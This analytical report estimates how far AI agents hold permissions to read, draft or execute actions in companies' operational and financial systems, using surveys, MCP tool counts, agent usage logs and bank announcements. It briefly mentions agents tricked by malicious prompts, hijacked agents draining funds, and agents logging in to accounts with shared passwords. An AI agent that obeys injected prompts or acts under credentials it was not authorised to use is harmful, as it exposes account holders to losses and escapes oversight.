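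The surveys disagree about how many firms let agents act. Only 2 percent of companies in the PYMNTS index would let agents act independently, while 46 percent of the UK firms already have agents executing actions within rules. Differences between countries and industries probably don't explain a more than twentyfold gap, since banks aren't known for being less cautious than other companies.

Part of the gap comes from how the pollsters counted. The PYMNTS shares add up to 98 percent, so each company evidently gave one answer for all its agents. The UK shares add up to 150 percent because firms reported every kind of agent they use. A bank with forty agents that look things up and one that restarts failed servers by itself would count toward the UK regulators' 46 percent, but an executive there who had to choose one level for PYMNTS would reasonably choose read only. In the Alliance's financial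 survey, whose categories add up to 100 percent, the share for agents that act alone is 24 percent, which is between the figures from the other two surveys.

The answers also depend on the kind of system, as they did among the executives. The UK firms' agents mostly work on code and office tasks. For payments and trades, at most 9 percent of firms reported using agents or planning to, which is much closer to the executives' answers.

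Some surveys count AI tools as agents, which inflates the figures for use and access. Saviynt used a broad definition, the Alliance included task bots, and Okta's question to executives gave Microsoft Copilot and GitHub Copilot as examples of autonomous systems that act "without human intervention". In response to Okta's question, 92 percent reported widespread or moderate use. Broad definitions don't explain all of the reported access, though, because Baron's respondents were asked about agents and still reported that agents had contact with internal applications at more than half of organizations.

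The choice of respondent affects survey results less than it first appears. In March 2026, the research firm Apprize360 surveyed 292 executives and 492 knowledge workers in seven countries for Okta. Ninety percent of the executives were confident in their organization's visibility into AI tools, but 52 percent of the workers had used one without approval. All of the workers had used AI in the previous three months, so the share in the whole workforce is probably lower. Executives clearly miss some of this use, but technology executives, who should know more about access than finance chiefs do, gave some of the most restrictive answers in the PYMNTS surveys. The UK survey also produced high figures for action and low ones for payments from the same respondents at the same firms.

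Agents can also have write access that no senior leader approved. Baron found that agents operate under a human user's identity at 31 percent of organizations, and that 52 percent say agents at least sometimes inherit access meant for a person or another system. Sixteen percent of the workers in Okta's survey had given an AI tool login credentials or passwords within a six-month period. Firms also have limited knowledge of their software suppliers' AI systems. 凤凰网 reports that only 24 percent of firms in the UK survey said they understood these systems in depth, and 81 percent relied mainly on the suppliers' own assurances.

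Hidden access exists, but none of these surveys shows how much of it is write access. Three quarters of Saviynt's respondents had found unsanctioned AI tools in use, but that figure includes chatbots used to edit emails. Even an agent with a clerk's login is subject to the same controls as the clerk, such as a rule that someone else must release payments. Hidden access is still a reason to allow for true figures higher than those organizations report, especially in finance, where the reported figures are low.

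The last possible source of bias is commercial interest. Saviynt, Okta, Zenity, Aembit (which paid for the survey Baron reports) and Anjuna (which sponsored the Alliance's financial survey) all sell products for controlling AI or its access, and Aembit and Zenity also helped write the questions. If this inflated the counts, sponsored surveys should find more agents than independent ones, but at least in finance they don't. The Anjuna-sponsored survey found agents at 62 percent of organizations, between the Cambridge Centre's 52 percent and the UK regulators' 80 percent, and its 3 percent for high autonomy is close to the regulators' 2 percent for broad autonomy.

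Sponsorship more visibly affects the headlines. Saviynt reports that 86 percent of security leaders "lack or don't enforce" access policies for AI identities, but that figure includes 36 percent who have partial policies and 8 percent who don't know. The underlying answers are still usable when the categories are separated.

### Today's share at each permission level

No survey directly measures the share of organizations at any of the five levels, but together the surveys limit the plausible range. The estimates below are for the end of 2026 and cover US and UK organizations with more than 1,000 employees. An organization counts at a level if at least one of its own agents, in live use, has that permission or a higher one, so the rows are cumulative. "Ledger and payments" means the organization's own books and bank accounts.

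| At least this level | Operational systems | Ledger and payments |
|---|---|---|
| Read only | 55–85% | 25–70% |
| Draft | 40–80% | 10–50% |
| Execute with approval | 25–60% | 3–20% |
| Execute within limits | 15–45% | 1–9% |
| Unrestricted | 0–3% | 0–1% |

For operational systems, the read-only range runs from 56 percent, the share of organizations in Baron's survey whose agents interact with internal applications, to slightly above 82 percent, the share that have agents at all. For execute within limits, the lower end is the Alliance's 24 percent reduced by about a third, because some of those agents are simple bots and some of their actions, such as sending an alert, change no records. The upper end is the UK regulators' 46 percent, rounded down. For execute with approval, the lower end is the full 24 percent, and the upper end adds all of the Alliance's "limited autonomy" group, although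 some of that group's agents probably only draft.

The evidence on finance is thinner. The bottom of the read-only range is the 27 percent of respondents in the Alliance's survey who use agents for back-office work (44 percent of those who use agents at all). The top is Saviynt's 71 percent, which includes copilots. For execute with approval, the 20 percent ceiling is the share of companies in the PYMNTS index that would let agents act at all. The 3 percent floor is below the 5 percent of finance teams that PYMNTS found using agents for cash flow, because some of those agents presumably only read data. For execute within limits, the ceiling is the UK figure for payments and similar activities, which is a high estimate because it includes planned use.

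The draft row is interpolated because nobody has asked about drafts. The unrestricted row is close to zero because agents with "broad" or "high" autonomy usually still have some limits, and a truly unrestricted agent in finance would violate segregation of duties.

All of these ranges are judgments, and most of the evidence on agents taking action comes from financial firms, whose habits may not carry over to a retailer or a hospital. Reasonable single starting values for "execute within limits" are 30 percent for operational systems and 4 percent for the ledger and payments. The 4 percent figure is less reliable because the table covers only access that organizations know about. If clerks at another 5 percent of companies were running agents under logins that can post entries without approval, the true figure would be 9 percent.

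## Usage data: what tools agents are given and what they do with them

Usage data come from records of the tools developers publish and install and the actions agents take, so they can show access that a manager answering a survey wouldn't know about. Their weakness is missing context. For example, an AI developer can see that a customer's agent ran a command, but usually can't see whether it changed official records or only a test copy.

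### Counting 177,436 tools

The largest count of agents' tools comes from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies risks from advanced AI. *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026) covers public MCP servers, which are small programs that each offer agents one or more tools for a particular service. A server for an accounting package might offer "read invoice" and "create invoice".

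Stein searched GitHub, the main code-sharing site, for projects described as MCP servers that had at least one star (a user's bookmark). He added servers from Smithery, a directory of MCP servers, for a total of 73,338 candidates. After removing duplicates, he used a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to remove entries that were only documentation or unrelated code. He kept the 19,388 genuine servers with clear tool descriptions. Together they offered 177,436 tools, published between November 2024, when MCP was released, and February 2026.

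The same model then sorted the tools into three classes based on each tool's name, description and required inputs. Perception tools gather information, for instance by querying a database. Reasoning tools process information, as a calculator does. Action tools change something outside the agent. This last class is much wider than write access to a system of record, because it includes editing a file, running a Python script and logging in to a website as well as executing a trade.

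To check the model's classifications, Stein had 14 people with master's degrees or doctorates in machine learning classify 100 items each. They agreed with the model on 81 percent of these three-way choices, and Fleiss' kappa was 0.7, where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. Six of the raters also judged how far each server could handle payments. They agreed with the model 83 percent of the time, but kappa was only 0.42, probably because most servers have nothing to do with payments and are easy to agree on. The payment counts are therefore less reliable than the split between reading and acting.

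Many published tools have no users, so Stein used downloads as a stand-in for use. He found monthly figures for 3,854 of the servers on NPM and PyPI, the standard sites for installing JavaScript and Python software. He counts each download of a server as one use of every tool on it. A server with one tool for reading files and nine for editing them adds nine uses of action tools, even if the agent only reads. Downloads also include repeat installs by a developer who sets up the server on each new virtual machine, and they omit companies that connect to a server hosted elsewhere. Thirteen servers account for 79 percent of NPM downloads, so a few wrong classifications could shift the totals. Stein warns that the figures may mostly show what developers are piloting.

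### What the rise of action tools measures

Action tools rose from 27 percent of downloads in November 2024 to 65 percent in February 2026. For servers published by registered companies, such as PayPal and Google, the share rose from 21 to 71 percent. Only 36 percent of published tools are action tools, so developers download them disproportionately often.

Most of the growth came from general-purpose tools that control a web browser or a whole computer. A browser tool belongs in the action class because it can click and type, but a developer may install it just to check that a web page loads. An agent's permission level also depends on how the company sets it up, not on the tool. The 65 percent therefore doesn't measure how many agents have write access, but it does show that companies no longer have to wait for the connections to be invented.

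Few of those connections involve finance. Tools for business management, finance and customer service make up 18 percent of published tools, but servers devoted mainly to such work receive 5 percent of server downloads, compared with 90 percent for software and IT. The 5 percent overstates finance's share, because the category also includes online shops and search-engine marketing. Download counts skew toward programmers, but not by enough to explain the gap, since software and IT still account for about 80 percent of use on Smithery, whose counts include hosted servers.

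### Payment servers and the 2.6-month doubling

Stein reports that the number of servers able to execute payments rose from 47 in January 2025 to 1,578 in February 2026, a factor of about 34 in 13 months. The number of doublings is

ln(1,578 / 47) / ln 2 ≈ 5.07,

and 13 months divided by 5.07 gives one doubling about every 2.6 months. If that pace held, there would be about a million payment servers by February 2028.

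Payment servers seem to have grown no faster than everything else on MCP, so their growth is a poor measure of how quickly companies are letting agents pay bills. Over the same 13 months, the number of public tools of every kind rose from about 4,888 to 177,436, a factor of 36, though the comparison is rough because the payment figure counts servers and this one counts tools. MCP was only two months old in January 2025, so almost anything built on it started near zero. Publishing a server also became easier. The share of new servers showing signs that a coding agent had helped write them in their first month rose from 6 percent in January 2025 to 62 percent by February 2026.

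It is also unclear what the 1,578 servers can do. Stein's payment scale runs from viewing payment information to creating a payment request, paying through a company such as Stripe, and finally paying directly, as with a blockchain transfer. The text describes the 1,578 as having "payment execution capabilities", but the chart caption describes them as servers "with any tools for payments", which would include a server that only looks up old invoices.

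Stein also finds a trend toward tools for direct cryptocurrency payments. An agent that holds the key to a cryptocurrency wallet can send funds without using a bank or an ERP system, so a thousand such servers would reveal little about supplier payments. The count also leaves out general-purpose tools and the private tools that large companies build for their own systems. For example, the classifier's instructions rate Desktop Commander, which can run any command on a computer, as having no payment function, although an agent with that tool and a bank login could pay a bill. The cryptocurrency tools inflate the count and the omissions lower it, and nothing in the data shows which effect is larger.

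The count is more useful as an early warning. An unofficial Google Calendar server appeared on GitHub in December 2024. Anthropic built a calendar tool into its chatbot in April 2025, and OpenAI followed in August. If payment tools follow the same path, hobbyists will release them several months before mainstream products include them, and employers will permit their use later still.

### What agents did in a million tool calls

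A tool call is a single use of a tool, such as opening one file or sending one email. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) draws on a random sample of 998,481 calls made by customers' agents through the company's public programming interface. Anthropic used its own model, Claude, to rate each call's risk and independence from its context. By Claude's estimates, 73 percent of calls had a human involved in some way, 80 percent came from agents with at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or an approval requirement, and 0.8 percent were irreversible.

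The 73 percent is an upper bound on the share of calls with a human involved. When Anthropic's staff checked a sample, Claude was nearly always right when it said no human was involved, but it sometimes said one was when none was. At least 27 percent of the calls, or about 270,000, therefore seem to have run without anyone involved, though many of them would only have read data. "Involved" also covers much more than approval, and may include a person who gives an instruction and then leaves.

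The 0.8 percent is also easy to misread because it is a share of calls, not jobs. Suppose an agent makes 20 calls to read an email, look up the supplier and check earlier invoices, then one call to send the money. Less than 5 percent of its calls are irreversible, but every job ends with a payment. Coding agents lower the average further because they make long runs of small, reversible edits. *AgentLogs* (2026), a dataset of 28.5 million tool calls by coding agents on GitHub, averages 45.6 calls per session. About 40 percent of the calls are file operations and 37 percent are shell commands.

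Software engineering accounts for nearly half of the calls in Anthropic's sample. Finance, sales, customer service and e-commerce each make up a few percent at most. Anthropic groups similar calls into clusters. The cluster of agents that trade cryptocurrency for profit has one of the highest autonomy scores, 7.7 out of 10, but Anthropic cannot tell whether the trades were real or simulated. The sample also includes agents that release bug fixes to live web applications. If those applications are real, these agents have write access to operational systems.

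Later figures suggest that agents are doing more of this operational work. *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (Anthropic, 2026) classifies about 400,000 sessions with Claude Code, the company's coding agent. The share of sessions spent mainly on operating software rose from 14 to 21 percent between October 2025 and April 2026. That category includes both writing (releasing and configuring software) and reading (monitoring it). In a typical session, people made about 70 percent of the decisions about what to do but 20 percent of those about how to do it, such as which commands to run. Approval screens cover the second kind of decision, which users mostly leave to the agent.

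### Whether looser control in software will carry over to finance

By default, Claude Code asks its user to approve each action, but users can turn this off. Anthropic's autonomy study found that people with fewer than 50 sessions used full auto-approval in roughly 20 percent of sessions, while those with about 750 sessions used it in over 40 percent. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 percent of turns compared with 5 percent for new users. Experienced users seem to have switched from checking every step to watching the agent and stepping in when needed.

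Growing trust with experience is the natural explanation, but selection may account for some of the difference. The data cover people who signed up after September 19, 2025, and Anthropic published them on February 18, 2026, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions averaged at least about five a day. Such heavy users may have been more willing from the start to let an agent run unattended.

The change is modest even at face value. New users approved at least some actions in about 80 percent of sessions, and experienced users did so in a little under 60 percent. So at most about a quarter of supervised use became unsupervised over a few months of heavy use. Programming also suits unattended agents unusually well, because a programmer can run tests to check the agent's code within minutes and restore the old version if it doesn't work. Anthropic gives ease of testing as a reason to doubt that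 other fields will follow the same curve. In accounts payable, a forged invoice can look exactly like a real one, and the company may not learn that it paid the wrong party until the real supplier asks for its money.

Watching an agent and interrupting it also works badly for payments, because a payment takes one step and can't be stopped halfway, as a programmer can stop a 40-minute job. A finance team would need a substitute, such as holding the day's payments for a few hours so that someone can review them.

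A developer can often turn off approvals alone, but an accounts clerk usually can't, because an administrator controls the setting and segregation of duties requires a second person. Approval requirements in finance will therefore probably loosen later than in software development, and in jumps. When a company raises its approval threshold from zero to $500, thousands of invoices a month may stop needing approval at once.

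In software too, how much people delegate to agents depends on the consequences of a mistake. In *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), a study of how developers supervise agents, participants working on live enterprise software usually delegated only small tasks. One said the agent typically ran for a "few dozen seconds to a minute". Developers like these let agents run freely on other projects, so familiarity with agents does not remove caution where a mistake would hurt customers.

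The best reason to expect some carry-over from programming to finance is the volume of work. On Anthropic's programming interface, 87 percent of calls on the simplest tasks had some human involvement, but only 67 percent on the most complex, partly because approving every step becomes impractical as steps multiply. Tasks are also getting longer. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) analyzed the use of Codex, OpenAI's agent for coding and other work. It found that in December 2025, 2.1 percent of users on individual plans made at least one request that a language model estimated would take an experienced person eight hours or more. By May 2026, the share was 25.6 percent. A company with 10,000 invoices a month would also find it impractical to approve every step, but unlike programmers, it can limit the loss from any one mistake with a cap in dollars.

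Product design will also affect how much people delegate. Anthropic's *Economic Index June 2026 report* (2026) compares Claude Code with the company's chatbot and Cowork, its agent for office work. Claude had more autonomy in Claude Code for 26 of 31 types of output, and the gap remained when the same model did the work. For a blog post, the median conversation in the chatbot or Cowork took 13 rounds of back-and-forth, while the median Claude Code session took one prompt. Part of the gap may exist because different people use these products. But a finance product that lets managers raise limits gradually would probably lead to more delegation than one with a single on/off switch.

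Finance teams will probably loosen their control over agents as they gain experience, starting with small, repeated payments to known suppliers. The software figure is a sensible upper limit, so fewer than a quarter of the finance teams that approve every payment will probably stop doing so over a similar few months.

### Skill files and the occupations that delegate most

People who repeatedly use an agent for the same job often write a skill file, a short document that describes the job and how to do it. In *Who Delegates to AI?*, Lee, Cheon and Kim (2026) treat a skill file, unlike a single chat, as evidence that someone has handed over a task. They collected 3.8 million skill files from public GitHub projects in July 2026 and kept 887,568 after removing duplicates, very short descriptions, files in other languages and files unrelated to work.

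Lee and colleagues compared the descriptions of 887,568 skills with 17,951 task statements from O*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of occupations. They used a language model to turn each text into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then scored the similarity of two texts by how close their lists were. A task's score is its average similarity to all the skills, and an occupation's score is the average over its tasks, with more weight given to important tasks. They call the result the Agentic Adoption Index.

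Computer programmers score highest at 0.191, followed by software testers (0.187) and management analysts (0.185). The median occupation scores about 0.11, and oral surgeons score lowest at 0.041. No accounting or finance occupation is in the top 20. Production, planning and expediting clerks, who schedule orders and materials, rank 13th. This is one of several signs that operational work is closer to software than bookkeeping is.

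The index is crude, however. It averages over every skill, so even 8,900 files that matched an occupation's tasks perfectly would raise that occupation's score by only about 0.009. A high score mostly means that an occupation's tasks are worded like skill files in general, which may be why natural sciences managers rank 11th. The index correlates at 0.56 with a measure of what AI could do in each occupation, but only at 0.26 with a measure of actual Claude use. Lee and colleagues conclude that it measures agents' potential to take over tasks more than their current use. It also doesn't measure permissions, since a skill for drafting a journal entry and one for posting it would have nearly the same description.

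### The gap between software and finance

By most measures, agents are used many times more in software than in finance, but the size of the gap depends on the product.

| Share of | Software and IT | Business and finance |
|---|---|---|
| Public MCP tools, to February 2026 | 67% | 18%, including customer service |
| Downloads of MCP servers, to February 2026 | 90% | 5%, including customer service |
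| Tool calls on Anthropic's interface, early 2026 | Nearly 50% | A few percent at most for finance |
| Claude Cowork sessions, May 2026 | 16% | 33% for business processes and operations |

The last row comes from 1.2 million sessions described in Anthropic's *How people are using Claude Cowork*. The largest category, business processes and operations, includes reconciling spreadsheets and combining scattered updates into one report. TechRadar's *Claude Cowork expands to mobile and web* reports 9 percent for software development and 7 percent for infrastructure. Office staff evidently delegate a lot of work once they have a product made for them. But a reconciled spreadsheet counts as a draft here, because the ledger doesn't change until somebody posts the corrections.

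None of these shares can be converted to a share of companies, because a firm's coding agent might generate a hundred times as many tool calls as its payment agent. The usage data support a higher starting value for operational systems than for the ledger and payments, but they can't confirm the survey-based values of 30 percent and 4 percent.

Agent use outside software has grown quickly, but from a small base. OpenAI's *Enterprise signals* reports that the number of weekly Codex users at its business customers grew 108-fold in legal departments and fivefold in engineering between February and June 2026. Johnston and colleagues found that in June the average legal user produced 1.9 percent of their AI output with Codex and the rest with ChatGPT, while the average engineer produced 26.8 percent with Codex. Across all business customers, 17.3 percent of users had used Codex in the previous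 four weeks.

Plugin use comes closer to measuring system access, because plugins can connect an agent to a company's data and let it act there. Around mid-2026, 9 percent of active users at typical customers used plugins each week, compared with 21 percent at the tenth of customers that used AI most heavily. Current levels are probably higher, since the number of Codex users grew more than fivefold in the first half of that year.

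OpenAI's staff show how quickly other departments can catch up with engineers in using agents when there are few obstacles. Johnston and colleagues report that engineers there had moved more than half of their AI use to Codex by January 2026, when legal and recruiting staff had barely started. Codex's share of AI use in those two departments reached about 20 percent by early April and about 75 percent within another month. Employees had unlimited use, training and a company-wide push, so the lag at other firms should be much longer than a few months.

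At OpenAI, 95 percent of active users work with plugins every week, but agents there have not obviously gained permission to change financial records. *How agents are transforming work*, an OpenAI report, says that the company's finance and business staff use Codex mainly for knowledge work, such as documents and analysis. The finance team's published workflows include one for treasury, which manages the company's cash. The agent links emails to banking projects, flags obstacles, recommends next steps and drafts replies. Every task described is at the "read only" or "draft" level, though OpenAI might well leave uses with broader permissions out of its publicity.

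## Vendor and bank disclosures: what has been switched on

Usage data rarely show which company is behind a tool call or whether the money is real. Vendor and bank announcements often do, and some include the approval rule, but the companies issuing them have products to sell or a share price to support. In the announcements from 2025 and 2026, agents inside large companies mostly look things up or prepare work for a person, while agents that spend money without approval for each payment mainly serve individual investors and merchants.

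### Four questions for any announcement

Suppose a company that sells customer-service software announces that its agent can issue refunds, and mentions that 10,000 businesses use the software. A reader should ask four things:

1. Is the function available, or still planned or in testing?
2. Is it on by default?
3. Do customers use it?
4. Does it run without approval of each item?

Each answer can shrink the number. Say the vendor has released the function to all 10,000 customers but leaves it off by default, and 2,000 switch it on. Of those, 600 use it on real orders, while the others never get past a trial. At 450 of the 600, a clerk confirms each refund. The remaining 150 let the agent pay refunds by itself up to some amount. The calculation is

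10,000 × 0.20 × 0.30 × 0.25 = 150,

or 1.5 percent of customers, and the vendor could truthfully put 10,000 in the headline.

Defaults matter because many administrators never change them. If the vendor had switched the function on by default, most of the 10,000 companies might have it on, some without knowing. A vendor could also change the approval setting from "ask" to "don't ask" in an update, which would move many companies up a permission level on the same day. Companies that test every update before installing it would probably notice, but smaller ones might not.

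Write access can differ within one product. Microsoft's Payables Agent can create supplier records with approval but can only draft ledger entries. Microsoft's documentation can't show how many customers use either function. Each vendor sets its own defaults, so Microsoft's caution is a poor guide to products from SAP, Oracle, Workday, Salesforce or ServiceNow.

Press coverage sometimes presents research as evidence of deployment. PYMNTS's *AI Agents Help Treasurers Move Faster* (2026) states that agents are "now performing core treasury functions autonomously", including decisions about cash during the day in the payment systems that banks use. Its first example is a working paper from the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks. Such research can show that an agent is able to do a job, but not that any treasurer has handed the job over. In a PYMNTS survey published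 less than two months later, 5 percent of finance teams used agents for cash flow.

### Many users, little authority

*BofA’s AI-Driven CashPro Chat and Transaction Search Capabilities Reach Record Usage* (2025) reports that nearly 70 percent of Bank of America's corporate clients use CashPro Chat, an assistant on the platform where companies manage their payments and deposits. Use rose 21 percent in a year. Bank of America (2026) reports that more than 18,000 customer service representatives use EricaAssist, which summarizes calls and suggests guidance while they talk to customers. According to American Banker's *'The data has to be perfect'*, about 200,000 of the bank's employees use AI in their daily work.

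These tools are available and in use, but they have almost no authority. Clients use CashPro Chat to find account information and track transactions, and EricaAssist leaves any action to the employee. The bank's chief executive, Brian Moynihan, told American Banker that a human has to stay in the loop for anything that takes real judgment. The 70 percent figure therefore doesn't measure the use of agents in corporate payments, which would require permissions several levels above those these tools have.

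Software development is again the exception. CIO Dive quotes a Bank of America executive as saying that 18,000 of the bank's developers use coding agents. These agents change code, although a developer may review the changes before they reach the systems customers use.

*Banks Stop Counting AI Hours and Start Counting Returns* (PYMNTS, 2026) reports that banks have for years promoted AI to investors by citing usage counts and hours saved, while few have disclosed how much money it makes. American Banker describes banks that count "calls deflected", a usage measure that can reward a bot for a quick but inaccurate answer. Bank of America, Société Générale and Commerzbank have now built AI savings into their financial plans, which investors can check. A savings target may give managers a reason to drop some approvals, since an agent that only makes suggestions saves less work than one that completes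 the task.

### BNY and Centalion: faster work with approval still in place

BNY, a US bank that holds and transfers assets for investment firms, uses agents in its back office. PYMNTS's *Banks Put AI Agents Through Performance Reviews* (2026), drawing on a Microsoft case study from May, gives the example of a fund manager who emails about a transfer that hasn't settled. The agent can read the email, pull the records and draft a reply. A human manager reviews the reply before it goes out, so this use is at the "draft" level. The number of open payment investigations at BNY fell by nearly 80 percent.

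A standard result about queues, Little's law, helps to interpret that figure. When work arrives and leaves at a steady rate,

open cases = new cases per day × average days to close a case.

BNY may be closing each investigation in about a fifth of the time it took before, with a manager still reviewing replies. For example, if 100 cases arrive each day and each takes 10 days, 1,000 are open at once. If cases keep arriving at the same rate and only 200 are open, the average case takes two days. The agent may not account for all of the change, because the bank could also have received fewer cases or changed other parts of the process.

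PYMNTS also reports that DBS, a Singapore bank, turned its best bankers' know-how into software. That could describe anything from a searchable manual to an agent that books transactions, so it doesn't establish what permission level, if any, the software has.

PYMNTS's *AI Agent Cuts Centalion’s Trade Finance Amendment Time 80%* (2026) reports that Centalion, a Geneva commodity trader formerly named Gunvor, uses an agent to prepare trade finance instruments from plain-language instructions. These include bank guarantees, in which a bank promises to pay if the trader doesn't. On the first credit facility where Centalion used the agent, the time to issue an instrument fell by about 55 percent and the time to amend one by about 80 percent. A treasury employee still approves every transaction. The agent counts as "execute with approval" if it submits the instrument itself, and as "draft" if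 the employee does.

An amendment that used to take Centalion 100 minutes now takes about 20, so dropping the approval could save at most another 20 minutes, a quarter of what the agent has already saved. Dropping it could save more when issuing an instrument, which still takes about 45 of every 100 minutes it used to.

Centalion therefore seems to get much of the benefit of an agent without giving up control, and BNY may be in the same position. This is a reason to expect many companies to stay at "execute with approval" for some time. The reason is weaker in accounts payable, where a team may handle thousands of small invoices and each approval takes more staff time relative to the amount at stake. Centalion plans to extend the agent to its other facilities, which would increase the agent's share of transactions without raising its permission level.

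In November 2026, the credit card company Hyundai Card reported success in a blockchain payments partnership with Kinexys, JPMorgan's blockchain business. PYMNTS's *Hyundai Card and JPMorgan Test AI Agents’ Payments Abilities* (2026) describes the work as a test of what agents can do with payments. A successful test shows that a payment can go through, but the companies must still decide whether to offer the function, to whom, and with what limits. The test also shows that part of JPMorgan was willing to try agent payments on its own terms, about a month after the bank's chief executive ruled out letting outside agents into customers' accounts.

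### Accounts and cards that agents can spend from

Some payment companies have begun to sell "execute within limits" as a product. PYMNTS's *AI Agents Are Getting Their Own Bank Accounts* (2026) reports that in September Ant International, a payments company, introduced a business account that an agent can hold. The agent moves money under set permissions, while Ant checks the agent's identity and monitors its activity in real time. The business can step in, but a payment goes ahead without its approval unless somebody stops it.

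Ant also promises to cover 100 percent of the losses when someone tricks an agent with a malicious prompt or the agent misreads an instruction. The promise is better evidence of confidence than an ordinary sales claim, since Ant loses money if agents fail often. But it could cost Ant little while agents handle small sums. Ant's protocol lets agents pay each other as little as $0.000001, and a billion payments of that size would total $1,000. A future announcement of a billion agent payments would therefore mean little without the dollar value.

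PYMNTS's *AI Agents Need Permissioned Funding Sources. Not Company Bank Accounts* (2026) argues for a different design, in which the company keeps its money in one place and gives the agent permission to spend it, with controls on the agent's identity, the amount, the payee and the purpose. The same controls determine whether the payment goes by virtual card, bank transfer or stablecoin, a digital token designed to hold a steady value. Finance departments already treat employees with company cards in much the same way. But giving the agent its own account can limit losses even if every other control fails. If the company puts $2,000 in the account and allows no overdraft, a hijacked agent can lose only $2,000.

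Individual investors can already give agents write access to their accounts. *Schwab CEO says firm is blocking rogue AI agents from client accounts* (Cohen, 2026) reports that the brokerage Robinhood announced in May that customers could connect outside agents to their accounts. The agents can trade shares and make credit card purchases without the customer approving each transaction. Scalable Capital, a German bank, opened its platform to ChatGPT, Claude and Grok in August with tighter limits. According to *‘You don’t want rogue agents’* (Hong, 2026), its customers can place trades through these assistants but have to approve the trades, and the assistants can't make payments or withdraw money.

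The two firms chose different permission levels for similar work within about three months, with access to much the same AI models. They presumably differ more in their willingness to take risks, or in the rules they face, than in what their customers' agents can do. Customers of both firms must first connect an agent, so the number of eligible accounts would greatly overstate use.

The table sorts the main cases by what the agent may do.

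| Permission level | Agent | Authority | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read only | Bank of America's CashPro Chat | Looks up accounts and transactions | Nearly 70% of corporate clients use it |
| Read only | Bank of America's EricaAssist | Summarizes calls and suggests guidance | More than 18,000 service staff use it |
| Draft | BNY's back-office agent | Drafts replies for a manager to review | Case study, May 2026 |
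| Draft | Microsoft's Payables Agent, for the ledger | Prepares invoices; a person approves posting | Available to customers |
| Draft or execute with approval | Centalion's trade-finance agent | Prepares instruments; an employee approves each | In use on its first facility |
| Execute with approval | Payables Agent, for supplier records | Creates a supplier once a person approves | Available to customers |
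| Execute with approval | Assistants at Scalable Capital | Place trades the customer approves; no payments | Open since August 2026 |
| Execute within limits | Outside agents at Robinhood | Trade shares and buy by card | Announced May 2026 |
| Execute within limits | Agents with an Ant account | Make payments under set permissions | Introduced September 2026 |

### Four refusals in one week

In September 2026, Meta launched Muse, a personal agent that can send emails and book travel. By mid-October, four of the largest US financial firms had said publicly that outside agents could not move their customers' money.

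JPMorgan Chase's chief executive, Jamie Dimon, spoke first, on the bank's October 13 earnings call. Hong quotes him as saying that letting in "just any outside agent" is too risky for clients and the bank. Bank of America followed the next day in an interview with CNBC. *Citi and Bank of America restrict AI agents from accessing accounts* (Albu, 2026) reports that Bank of America thinks a human should approve money leaving an account, and that it will limit agents' access while it works out who is liable for payments an AI authorizes. Citigroup said it does not allow third-party agents to log in to customers' accounts or make transactions in them. Schwab's chief executive, Rick Wurster, told investors on October 15 that his firm was also blocking unauthorized agents.

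The firms still let some agents read account data. Citigroup's customers can give limited read-only access to certain open banking providers, which pass account data to other companies. A JPMorgan spokesperson told Hong that the bank supports data sharing through such providers when the customer authorizes it. Muse's users can already connect their accounts through Plaid, an open banking provider, so that the agent can see their balances, transactions and investments.

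Schwab limits its connection to Claude for Financial Advisors, an Anthropic product, to read-only access. EconoTimes' *Schwab Tests Trader AI Access While Barring Model From Moving Money* (2026) describes a pilot in which traders can connect one AI model through Schwab's own MCP connection. Wurster told investors that a growing number of clients were already trading through language models and direct software connections, but added, "We do not allow them to move money." A client can lose a great deal on a bad trade, but whatever is left stays in the account, while a transfer can send everything to a stranger. Outside agents will probably be allowed to trade well before they are allowed to make transfers, and a forecast that combines the two would be hard to interpret.

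Banks also have a financial reason to keep these agents out. Albu reports that US lenders have told regulators that agents could move customers' idle deposits into products that pay more. The chief economist of Apollo, an investment firm, has estimated how much this could cost banks. The average US checking account pays 0.1 percent, and an agent could automatically move the cash to an account paying between 3.3 and 5 percent. JPMorgan, Bank of America and Wells Fargo hold $1.6 trillion in deposits that pay no interest. Paying 3 percent on that money would cost them about $47 billion a year, close to half their combined earnings.

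A forecast depends partly on whether banks stop outside agents from moving money mainly because of risk or because of profit. Better ways to identify agents, and agreed rules on who pays for mistakes, would answer the security objection within a few years. They wouldn't make banks more willing to lose cheap deposits, which would take competition or regulation. The evidence on motive is mixed. PYMNTS's *Big Banks Won’t Let Outside AI Agents Move Money* (2026) reports that JPMorgan is building its own Smart Cash sweep, a service that moves spare cash automatically, so the bank evidently doesn't object to automation as such. But a bank that cared only about deposits would have reason to block read access too, because an agent that can see a customer's balance can advise the customer to move it.

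PYMNTS reports that Bank of America is writing liability rules with agent developers, which suggests that its refusal is partly a delay. The Consumer Bankers Association, a US trade group, warns that legal limits on customers' liability may not apply when an agent pays. Meta and the AI company Sierra are developing a protocol named Poppy that would let an agent identify itself to a business and show that it has the customer's permission.

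### How well the refusals hold

Banks can block only the agents they recognize. *Banks aren't ready for AI agents moving money, experts warn* (Pape, 2026) reported in June that two industry leaders at a banking conference considered banks' fraud and identity controls unsuited to software that acts as the customer. CBS News' *AI agents are roaming around consumers' bank accounts*, citing an October 22 report by Axios, said major US banks had detected unauthorized agents inside customers' accounts. In many cases, the customer had given the agent a username and password. *Bank of America tells customers to stop sharing banking passwords with AI* (Collins, 2026) reported that the bank made this appeal on October 28, two weeks after announcing its limits. The appeal suggests that the bank's software does not reliably stop such logins.

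Schwab is unusual in giving a number for login attempts by agents. Cohen quotes Wurster as saying that a particular agent might try to log in "30, 40, 50 times" a week. Wurster concluded that few clients want to give agents their credentials. The count looks small compared with the number of people who have such agents. CNA's *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy* (2026) reports Mark Zuckerberg saying that more than 10 million people in the US and Canada had set up Muse accounts in a month and a half. If even 1% of them were Schwab clients, those 100,000 people would together be making perhaps 50 attempts a week.

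Demand for agents that log in to brokerage accounts was probably low in October. The count of 50 is so far below 100,000 that this is likely even if Schwab missed most of the agents. But the count could also be low for other reasons. It leaves out agents that Schwab's software mistook for clients, and an agent using the client's own browser and password may be hard to distinguish from the client. Muse users who only want advice can instead connect their accounts through Plaid where their bank or broker permits it. Wurster also has a reason to play down demand, since fear of Muse had sent Schwab's shares down more than 6 percent in one session.

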